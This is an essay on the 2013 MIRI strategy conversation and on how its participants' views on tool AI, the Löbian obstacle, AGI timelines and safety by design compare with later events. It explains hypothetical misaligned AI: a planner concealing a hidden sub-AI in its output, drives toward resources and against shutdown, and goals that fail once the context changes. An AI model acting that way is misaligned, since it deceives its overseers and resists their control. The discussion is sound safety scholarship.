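# The October 2013 conversation on MIRI's strategy: what Steinhardt, Karnofsky, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser expected of AI, and what happened

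## The meeting and the strategy it was called to discuss

On 27 October 2013 five people met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI much more capable than people. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, which means a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can. Nobody then knew how to build one. MIRI's staff thought that an AGI would by default be disastrous for humanity, and that somebody had to work out well beforehand how to make one safe. The three visitors, like their hosts, came from the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good. They did not dismiss the worry, but they doubted that MIRI's approach to it was sensible.

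Two of the five worked at MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, had co-founded the organisation in 2000. He has stayed with it and in recent years has argued publicly for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, left in 2015 and later made grants for AI policy work at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. He later co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, and Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he had joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. According to his Berkman Klein Center profile, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling the risks of its own models. Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He is now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is married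 to Karnofsky. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. He became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

Karnofsky called the meeting. At the start of MIRI's transcript (2014), he said that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often complained to one another about MIRI's strategy, but added, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why". He asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to explain that first.

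### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The complaint went back to at least 2010, when a post on GiveWell's blog (2010) granted that AI carried enormous risks but judged that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then named, was not a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed his doubts by phone with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters. Amodei was also on the call, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the edited record, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky asks which of the institute's papers or tools were likely to be useful, and Tallinn answers that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published on 11 May 2012, explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

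The argument he was attacking went roughly as follows. An AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to make the score as high as it can. It will be too powerful for anyone to stop. People value only a tiny subset of the things a utility function could reward, so unless the designers take great care, the AGI will pursue something else and humanity will not survive. MIRI used the term "Friendly AI" for a very powerful AI that reliably acts on human values.

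The claim about power was based on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people can design a better machine, which can design a better one again, and ability may climb very fast. This is called "foom" in the 2013 conversation. It is a narrower claim than the common one that technology or the economy will speed up, and it matters for strategy because an intelligence explosion would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes.

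Karnofsky had three objections. The first was that launching an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly function would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if a hundred of the most qualified people in the world had checked the argument for its safety. He put the chance of disaster in that case above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them against experience. His last objection was that the whole scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If ordinary software kept improving step by step, future tools might make any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 useless. He thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

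The objection that people remembered came between these and used Google Maps as its example. The program considers many routes, scores each one and displays the best. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such software a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The tool then displays the result, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. He saw no reason why an AGI could not simply display its results, and he complained that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility. The participants came to call such a system a "Google Maps AGI". It might also help people solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make earlier theoretical work on the problem redundant.

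In the post, Karnofsky criticised the organisation as strongly as its ideas. He found few impressive endorsements and little effort to test its work against outside standards. He also thought its achievements did not support its belief in its own superior rationality. He cited the theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the rest were incorrect but the institute had not yet answered them clearly in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group.

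Yudkowsky answered in 2013 that the Google Maps AGI is less safe than it looks, because it is already a planner. People can check a route across town at a glance, but they can't check a plan for something no human understands, which is the kind of plan they would want an AGI to make. He imagined asking one for a way to cure malaria. Its design includes a small second AI, because that helps cure malaria, and the explanation mentions this only as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The users find the explanation too hard to follow and go ahead anyway. Amodei disagreed, arguing that the machine's own forecasts with and without the extra component would diverge, and that anyone who had it print them out would see that something was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that this would work unless somebody had limited its forecasts to a year, on the theory that an AI without long-term plans is safer.

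His general worry was about convergent instrumental goals, which are sub-goals useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips both do better with more computing power and resources, and both fail if someone switches them off. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro, who called such sub-goals "basic AI drives". Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states a version of it for any sufficiently intelligent agent. In the conversation, Yudkowsky compared the resulting safety problem to whack-a-mole, because a designer can think of a restriction that stops one bad sub-goal but there are a hundred others. He saw no way out except to give the machine the right values or find some remarkable general solution.

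A systems administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a more practical difficulty. When one of their scripts reliably gives the right answer, they let it act on the answer without asking, because the point is to save human attention. On this view, a tool's owners will turn it into an agent, so nobody has to prove that it must become one. Karnofsky had considered a similar possibility, that people would build agents in a race for power. He thought this called for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of Friendliness.

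The two men also disagreed about the purpose of the example. Yudkowsky had understood it as a proposal for how to build AI. Karnofsky said he had taken pains to deny this and had offered it only as a possibility that MIRI ought to engage with. His post mostly supports his account, but he made stronger claims in it than he acknowledged at the meeting. He called tool AGI the right "default picture" of how AGI will work, and MIRI's approach far more dangerous than the ordinary one.

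### MIRI's turn to mathematics

By the time of the meeting, the organisation had changed its name and most of its programme. It had passed its rationality training to a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality, and its annual conference to Singularity University. In April 2013 it announced, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, that it would do less public outreach and prioritise research on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Strategy research, the study of how AI might develop and what could help, would get less than half of the research budget.

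The published reasons were mostly practical. University groups at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Few people could do good strategy research, and academics tended to ignore it because it was speculative and rested on assumptions they did not share. But a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk at all. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI divided its open questions into mathematics problems and philosophy problems, which were too confused to state exactly (how to extrapolate human values, for example), and hoped to gradually turn the philosophy problems into mathematics problems. It worked mainly through small workshops, which cost about $5,000 each. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, roughly as much public Friendly AI research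 appeared that year as in all the years before it.

In the conversation, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave different accounts of the change. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he did not expect it to start, so the mission was to "just go do it" by finding people who could map the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and finding the money to pay them. He had little hope of handing results to an AGI project that had not cared about safety from the outset. He wanted a community of researchers, and whether they could influence anyone else was secondary.

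Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI had to start because no one else would, but he was less certain than Yudkowsky how events would go, and his reasons were more varied. He thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI. One was how much harder it is to reach a Friendly AI than a similar design that would be worse than a paperclip maximiser. Technical work also attracted abler people than strategy did, and he wanted those people to work on strategy as well. He was already drawing workshop participants into a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. His case therefore depended less than Yudkowsky's on the mathematics succeeding.

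### The Löbian obstacle

According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), the organisation's primary concern was that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. An AI that rewrites itself many times has many chances to damage its own goals. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of doing so, the goals would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Testing can make the risk per rewrite small, but even a small risk accumulates. A valid proof from true axioms carries no such risk. For this reason, Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which introduces a draft paper on his work with Marcello Herreshoff, argues that something like proof may be appropriate for some kinds of self-modification.

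Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits how far an agent can trust a successor by proof. Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The successor is supposed to be cleverer, so the agent cannot check its future actions one by one. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. To get this, it must prove within T that □P → P for every relevant statement P, where □P means "T proves P". Löb's theorem says that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The agent can therefore get the assurance only for statements it could have proved anyway, and it cannot have the general assurance it needs unless T is inconsistent. It can still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can trust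 only one with weaker axioms again, so the axioms weaken with each generation. *Tiling Agents*, a reference entry on the LessWrong community's website, defines the Löbian obstacle as this inability to form trust by proof. "Tiling" refers to agents that repeat themselves through their successors, like tiles on a floor.

The draft paper offered technical ways round the obstacle in simple settings but left open the more important case of agents that reason with probabilities. Yudkowsky compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess computer, but someone who can't give one is confused about the game. He did not claim that a real AI would look like the agents in the paper.

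In the conversation Yudkowsky went further, saying that the obstacle was "not a big obstacle to AI" and that the eventual theory might well take a route on which it never came up. He said MIRI had picked it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on, and that he found it extremely hard to carve out such problems. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, but had always taken him to mean that the obstacle was minor, not that it might not be an obstacle at all. Yudkowsky was baffled that this was so hard to get across. But if an organisation presents one problem as its main result, people will assume the problem is important, whatever the disclaimers.

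A commenter under the tiling post had raised the same point as an objection, suggesting that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, in which case work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal attempt is worthwhile because it shows exactly what it cannot do. That is a fair defence of starting somewhere, but it gives much less reason to think this starting point was better than another. Steinhardt told the meeting he was much more excited about a different problem, how an AI could acquire a utility function it does not know at the outset. Yudkowsky said he could state problems of that sort too, but less crisply.

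### The three questions and the transcript

Late in the discussion, Karnofsky listed what he called the big three questions: whether friendliness needs to be built in from the ground up, whether trying to engage academia is worthwhile (both whether it could be done and whether it would do good), and whether MIRI's research agenda is a good one. He said they had not talked about the agenda at all up to then. His list at the start of the day had been slightly different, and included the question of whether MIRI should try to build its own Friendly AI or produce research for everyone to use. The disagreement about academia had turned out to be partly a misunderstanding, since Muehlhauser considered engaging academics a large part of his job. The participants still disagreed about whether to approach mathematicians or people who worked on AI, and about how much of the work was safe to do in public.

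According to its page introducing the transcript, MIRI recorded and transcribed much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased the text for clarity and brevity and to protect the privacy of some content. The edited transcript is 62 pages long, and quotations from it may differ from what the speakers said. In a note inserted into the exchange on the Löbian obstacle, Steinhardt warns that his remarks there were attempts to understand Yudkowsky and do not reflect his own beliefs.

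The same page includes a summary of twelve disagreements, which is less neutral than its layout suggests. Steinhardt drafted it. Yudkowsky felt that several points expressed his view poorly and sent back his own versions. Steinhardt added these, mostly unchanged, beside the original statements, and Yudkowsky later edited them again. Muehlhauser then circulated the text, and the participants dropped a couple of points because they couldn't agree on the wording. Everyone approved the final version, but it often gives Yudkowsky's positions in wording he had written and revised himself, while Steinhardt largely worded those of Karnofsky and Amodei. Where the summary and the transcript differ in emphasis, the transcript is usually the better guide to what was in dispute that day.

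Neither document contains a forecast of when AGI will arrive, whether as an expected year or as a probability by some date. The participants mention spans of years, such as Yudkowsky's "random AGI project 30 years from now", only while arguing about something else.

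## How far off advanced AI was thought to be

In MIRI's transcript of the conversation, Yudkowsky looked thirty years ahead three times. He doubted that anyone could make an AGI project thirty years in the future safe by handing it a set of results. When Steinhardt admitted that he knew of nobody working on how an AI should acquire its goals, Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years. Later, in the argument about academics, he described and resisted a theory that a "great watershed event in 30 years" would make everyone take AI seriously. He seems to have used thirty years to mean roughly a generation, not to forecast AGI around 2043, since his own median estimate at the time was several years earlier.

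Yudkowsky used his larger figures to express difficulty. He was frightened of systems that choose how to modify themselves by trial and error, and thought that another 50 years of research might make one useful. He thought an oracle without goals, an AI that only answers questions, would take 50 years of work beyond what Friendly AI needed. He gave no date for Friendly AI, so we can't work out a date for the oracle. Amodei pointed out that 50 years was hardly impossible, and took the claim to be only that an oracle was harder than something that would happen earlier. Yudkowsky more or less agreed and added "I usually figure 200", because people could build almost anything in 200 years, even a superintelligence that didn't believe in the number 17. Amodei's version of the claim is a ranking, so it can be checked without dates.

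Amodei gave only one date, and it was also part of a hypothetical. He supposed that somebody, probably Google, would build a system with the visual ability of the human cortex "maybe within 10 or 20 years", and asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable putting it inside a Friendly AI. His question didn't depend on when the system was built. But because he specified a builder, an ability and a period, his remark is easier to test than anything else said that day.

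One of the thirty-year remarks has already proved wrong. Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would be working on how AI could learn what people value, but a great many people now are. Steinhardt answered him at the time with the example of software that watches a person drive and infers which kinds of road the driver prefers. Yudkowsky thought this far too limited, since the programmers had classified the roads beforehand. In 2017 Amodei, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which a system learned its goal from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. AI companies now train most chatbots with descendants of that method. Yudkowsky can still argue, as he did in 2013, that learning what people approve of is different from learning what they value.

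### Estimates from outside the meeting

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report last modified in September 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) summed up his position on AI timing as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His main example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated in 1988 how much computing power would match a human brain. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years before Moravec expected, and no AI appeared. Yudkowsky argued that the hardware required is very uncertain, and that "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number".

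He accepted that even this kind of ignorance must correspond to some probability distribution over the decades. According to the report, his median was 45 years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, another researcher in MIRI's circle. An earlier version gave the medians as roughly 2035 and 2080. After a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, Yudkowsky removed the years but kept the 45-year difference, calling attempts to time the intelligence explosion a huge distraction.

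The two men had discovered the gap that January, in the comments under ahartell (2013), *Update on Kim Suozzi (cancer patient in want of cryonics)*. Shulman wrote there that his median for roughly human-level AI, if no catastrophe stopped progress, was near the end of the century. Yudkowsky asked for an exact figure, and Shulman averaged his last several predictions to get 2083. Yudkowsky found this "enormously optimistic", since he expected AGI to be fatal by default. He said that if he believed it, he would put almost all his time into launching the Center for Applied Rationality and write much more about biological catastrophes and global warming. So the date mattered to his plans, whatever he said later about distractions. When another commenter was surprised that MIRI's researchers had not settled the question among themselves long ago, Yudkowsky joked that he might have been absent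 from the office that day.

Shulman argued that AI had already had about 60 years of rapidly improving computers, and that hardware would probably improve more slowly because chip features were approaching the size of atoms. He also thought the trends in games, speech, vision and navigation suggested that human performance was decades away even on tasks much easier than general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that if AGI had still not arrived by 2120, he would have to believe that computer hardware had stalled soon after 2013, machine learning had stagnated, nobody had solved protein folding, and the usual estimates for copying a human brain into a computer were badly wrong.

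Shulman's curves have been less accurate than Yudkowsky's list. Programs matched people at Go and at many speech and image tasks within a few years, and DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020. But nobody is close to copying a human brain into a computer, and Yudkowsky's date of 2035 is still nine years away.

Muehlhauser was more cautious than either. MIRI (2013) posted his article *When Will AI Be Created?* on 15 May, in a week when several journalists had written about the subject and Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* had given 2040 as the date. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. He had good reason to distrust experts, because Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) had examined 95 dated predictions and found that those by experts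 contradicted one another and looked no different from those by amateurs, or from older predictions that had already failed.

Expert opinion, though of uncertain value, was close to Yudkowsky's. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a combined median of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known member, expected AI only about five years earlier than the respondents did, despite MIRI's reputation for expecting it unusually soon. He disagreed with them much more about what would happen once such machines existed.

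### Neural networks and vision

A neural network is made of many simple connected units and learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections. Yudkowsky remembered a period when researchers had celebrated networks they did not understand. He said such networks were still around, "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt was astonished and told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky tried to make an exception for deep belief networks, which researchers trained one layer at a time and whose inner layers they could inspect. Steinhardt said this was only new branding.

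Steinhardt was right, and the evidence was already public. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had used a large neural network to win the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the object in a photograph. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Yudkowsky was not following that part of the field closely.

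Yudkowsky said that people now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed, but this turned out to be wrong. Researchers mostly dropped the layer-by-layer method and trained whole networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. Today's leading language models are trained the same way, and nobody can tell how they work by looking at the connections. Steinhardt was closer to right in a broader judgement, recorded in MIRI's summary of the disagreements, that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

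Amodei gave 10 to 20 years, or 2023 to 2033, for a broad visual system that customers could use to fly a plane or steer a robot around a room. For a while this looked much too slow, because by February 2015, sixteen months after the meeting, teams at Microsoft and Google had reported ImageNet error rates below 5 per cent, slightly better than a person who had practised the task. But naming the object in a photograph, which ImageNet tests, is only a small part of what such a system would have to do.

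His range held up better against that broader standard. In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models questions that a sighted person can answer at a glance, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged below 60 per cent correct. The researchers chose these drawings to expose a weakness, so the models misread ordinary pictures less often than the score suggests. But the best systems still lacked the visual ability of the human cortex eleven years after Amodei's remark.

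### An oracle that understands English

Steinhardt described a question-answering system to identify what Amodei and Yudkowsky disagreed about. It would understand English as well as people do, turn each question into a precise logical and probabilistic form, look up the information needed in a large database and return an answer. He and Amodei thought something like this was plausible. Yudkowsky thought a system without goals was possible in principle, and safe, but extremely hard to make.

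He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and asked how an AI without goals could have design goals. If it could not help with its own design, human programmers would have to understand all the necessary algorithms by themselves, which was his reason for the extra 50 years. Amodei suggested a compromise, a system that has goal-like processes inside it but only prints an answer at the top level. This made no sense to Yudkowsky. He said that plenty of programs score alternatives and choose among them, and that what mattered was whether a system scored its options by their consequences in the world.

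Language models now answer questions in English on almost any subject. OpenAI's GPT-3 did so unevenly in 2020, and ChatGPT brought the ability to the public in 2022, without anyone having built a Friendly AI first. Unlike Steinhardt's design, these models have no separate logical form and need no database. A neural network learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and the ability to answer questions comes with it. Yudkowsky had assumed that people would have to understand the algorithms of thought before they could build such a system without an AI's help. Training by gradient descent produced those algorithms instead, and people still don't understand them. He was wrong about oracles partly because he was wrong about neural networks.

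Whether this refutes his ranking depends on whether a language model counts as free of goals, and people who study the models disagree about that. The argument that it does is that the first and longest stage of training rewards only accurate prediction. A network trained this way will continue a physics lecture or a ransom note equally well, and does nothing to bring about one future over another. The argument against is that people with goals wrote the text, so to predict their words the network has to represent what the writers are trying to do, and it can then imitate them. After the first stage, developers also train the model for results, rewarding answers that people prefer, correct solutions and programs that pass their tests. Many current models also work as agents, carrying out long tasks using other software.

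Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong about how hard it would be to get useful answers from a system with few or no goals of its own. His case is stronger for the most capable systems. Developers found that training for results made the models much more useful, and few of them now offer a pure predictor as their main product.

He also expected commercial AI to "stay well below human levels of abstraction" until a sudden jump. He could imagine a word processor that wrote a macro to finish the job after a user renamed a few variables, and said it might well exist before the end of the world. Steinhardt did not expect much more, and said that inferring a user's sub-goals and tactics was a really hard problem that nobody was working on yet. Ordinary subscribers can now describe a program in a paragraph and have a model plan it, write it and fix the errors.

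### AI that helps to build AI

According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt held that AIs below human level would "not have a huge impact on the development of subsequent AIs". The transcript is less clear. Answering Yudkowsky's question about design goals, Steinhardt says that programmers already have software to assist them, and he and Amodei list compilers, programming environments and proof assistants to show that a tool can help build things without having goals. Amodei later suggested that a growing set of such tools might help programmers about as much as Yudkowsky's goal-directed AI would. Neither of them says in the transcript that the help would be small, but Steinhardt drafted the summary, so it is fair to attribute the stronger claim to him.

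Steinhardt's claim has held up badly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, including work that goes into the next model. One could partly defend the claim by saying that these systems are no longer below human level, but they still fall short of people in enough ways that few researchers would say so without qualification. Programmers were also relying on much weaker models several years ago.

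Yudkowsky was right that people and AIs would build AI together. His entry in the summary makes a more specific claim, which fits the present less well, that building a very powerful AGI involves the AI carrying out goal-directed optimisation on itself. Today a model at an AI company writes training code, runs experiments and suggests changes, but the company then trains a new network, and the old model does not rewrite its own connections. This gives people more time to react, because each new model takes months and a great deal of hardware, and staff can stop at any point. Amodei, who in 2013 doubted that AI assistance had to be dangerous, now wants to use that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

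### The participants' later dates

In October 2015, Muehlhauser wrote an informal review for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of the evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. He said he did no literature search because he had followed this small field closely since 2011. The survey results he reported included estimates from the most-cited living AI scientists of the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing. Their median estimate was 2050 and their mean was 2072, with a standard deviation of 110 years. He recommended repeating the survey every three to five years, with more effort to get people to reply.

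Karnofsky first gave a number in May 2016, when he wrote on Open Philanthropy's blog that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He defined this as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He did not claim that it was likely, but the chance was high enough for a funder to make AI a priority. By 2021 he put the probability at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The following year he began to write about "nearcasting", his term for asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one. This was a considerable change of emphasis from 2012, when he had argued that future tools might make present work on safety obsolete.

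Steinhardt took the most systematic approach. In 2021 he paid for a forecasting contest on several AI benchmarks, including two he had helped to create, MATH (competition problems in mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). The best model then scored about 7 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and just over 50 per cent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic about 2025, but a Google model reached 50.3 per cent by June 2022. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent by that date, and the result was 67.5 per cent. The forecasters were paid for accuracy and were looking only a year ahead, but they still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a 2023 essay, Steinhardt expected a language model of 2030 to be better than people at specific tasks such as coding, hacking and mathematics.

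Amodei has given the earliest dates of the five. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. This was too early for the software industry as a whole, but a fair guide to where the leading laboratories were heading. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) said that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. His company raises money on such expectations, which is a reason for some caution. Even so, someone who had believed him since 2024 would have been less surprised by events than someone who had relied on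 the surveys.

Yudkowsky has mostly kept to his 2013 position and avoided naming years. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that the outcome of building superintelligence is easy to predict but the date is not. When a *Guardian* interviewer pressed him in 2024, he said the time left looked more like five years than fifty, and could be two or ten. He has been more willing to bet on particular events. In 2022 he gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave at most 8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. One result is weak evidence for choosing between two such low estimates, but this was the second time that Yudkowsky had expected faster progress than someone else in this circle and his forecast had fared better.

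AI researchers as a group expected a longer wait. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, reported a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, assuming that science continued without disruption. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2047 date is later than Amodei's partly because the survey's definition is stricter, since a system could do brilliant science for years before it outperformed people at every task. It is also twelve years later than the 2035 date that Yudkowsky removed from his report in 2013.

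## Whether safety had to be designed in from the start

Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to be able to add safety to a finished AI. In MIRI's transcript, he says there might be some technique for taking a "cognitive engine, built of arbitrary stuff" and getting a Friendly AI out of it, but he didn't know what it would be and was not counting on it. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about a program's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who just want it to work with little effort. He expected the quickest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody would choose if safety came first.

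Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree. On his "sliding scale", the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in development their results can be added. Building safety in from the ground up needs the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody has to persuade the developers to do it. By this reasoning, an organisation that insists on the ground-up approach should put most of its effort into persuasion, unless it plans to build the AI itself. MIRI, however, had decided that spring to do less outreach.

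Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision program that had learned from examples and whose inner workings nobody could describe exactly. He asked at what level designers would have to start thinking about goals if they put 80 such modules together "like Legos".

Yudkowsky's answer was more permissive than his general claim suggests. If one part of an AI searches for proofs and another part checks them, he thought the designer needn't care how the first part finds them, as long as it is not itself a hostile superintelligence. He was less worried about parts that only form beliefs than about parts that choose actions, especially actions that modify the system itself, because a mistake there can permanently change the system's purpose. He was "basically happy" to put Amodei's vision module into a Friendly AI if people understood the learning algorithm and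 the module made no decisions. He feared a module that was a "goop of evolving programs", some of which had already escaped from their test environment. Amodei thought Google was unlikely to build that, if only because it would be bad design.

They still disagreed about the order of work. Yudkowsky thought that a designer who started with a Friendly architecture could use any effective method in many parts of it. He thought it might be possible to salvage pieces of a finished conglomerate, but probably not to fit a Friendly architecture over the whole.

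AI companies have since worked in the order Yudkowsky advised against, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests only after the main stage of its training. Their systems also lack the division that made the vision module acceptable to him, since a single opaque network both interprets the picture and decides what to do. This has worked well enough for everyday use. But he was talking about systems far more capable than people, and he denied that good behaviour under ordinary conditions was much evidence of how such systems would behave.

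### Statistical guarantees and smiling faces

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky distrusted every kind of statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky said he trusted a guarantee for what it actually covered. For example, if someone made 1,000 independent draws from a barrel whose contents stayed the same, and none failed, he would accept that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

The arithmetic roughly supports him. After 1,000 draws without a failure, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should put the chance of failure on the next draw at 1 in 1,002. The true rate, p, could be higher. The chance of 1,000 draws without a failure is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 in 1,000. Yudkowsky mentioned a 99.99999 per cent chance of working for a superintelligence. By the same calculation,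 it would take about 30 million trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone.

All of this depends on future cases coming from the same distribution as the ones already tested. Yudkowsky thought that an AI becoming superintelligent would change many conditions at once, including some that nobody had been able to vary beforehand. He called this context change, and it made him doubt that testing could justify even 90 per cent confidence. He wanted something like proof of the AI's reasoning, though he agreed that logic was a poor way to describe the outside world. The AI's beliefs could stay probabilistic, but it should be able to rewrite itself without adding a new risk of error each time. This concern was behind MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle.

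Muehlhauser gave the example of a Mars probe, for which engineers combine tests, proofs and spare hardware. Steinhardt pointed out that space is an unusually easy environment because it contains so little. He and Yudkowsky agreed that AGI would be much harder than a probe, but Steinhardt took this as a reason to rely more on statistics.

Yudkowsky illustrated the possible effect of context change with an AI that makes people happy, when its only way to do so is to get them to smile. This works 10,000 times. Then the AI becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it covers everything with tiny smiley faces. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not have shown whether its goal was happiness or smiles, because an AI with either goal would have passed them.

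Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said its model of the world was very brittle. Amodei asked how an AI that knew in detail what causes smiling, as it would need to in order to make people smile at all, could confuse a smile with happiness. Yudkowsky replied that it "totally understood the difference" and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI because they knew only its past behaviour. Steinhardt was not satisfied. He argued that the world changes all the time, so an AI that relied on such superficial regularities would break down long before it became dangerous. A few months later, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised, he told Muehlhauser that he would introduce AI safety to other researchers as the problem of avoiding unacceptable errors in poorly engineered software.

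Experiments have since produced the failure on a small scale. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end without collecting the coin. Steinhardt and Amodei were wrong to find this kind of failure implausible, though this example is far less serious than an AI taking over the world.

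### Natural categories

Amodei had a more general reason for optimism. He suspected that many potentially dangerous AIs would fail before they could do much harm, for example because they had been raised in a virtual world and carried false assumptions into the real one. Safety and competence would then tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but saw no reason why the reverse should be true.

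He argued that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will make wrong predictions, which its healthy parts can detect. If an accident changes a tenth of its utility function, no prediction fails, and the other nine tenths cannot detect the error.

He applied the same test to concepts. He called a category natural if a learner would form it simply because it helps predict what comes next. He thought the question "is Terri Schiavo a person?" depended on a category that wasn't natural. Schiavo was an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Someone could know every medical fact about her and still not know the answer, because the question is partly about what we value. According to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt, Karnofsky and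 Amodei all thought the category was natural.

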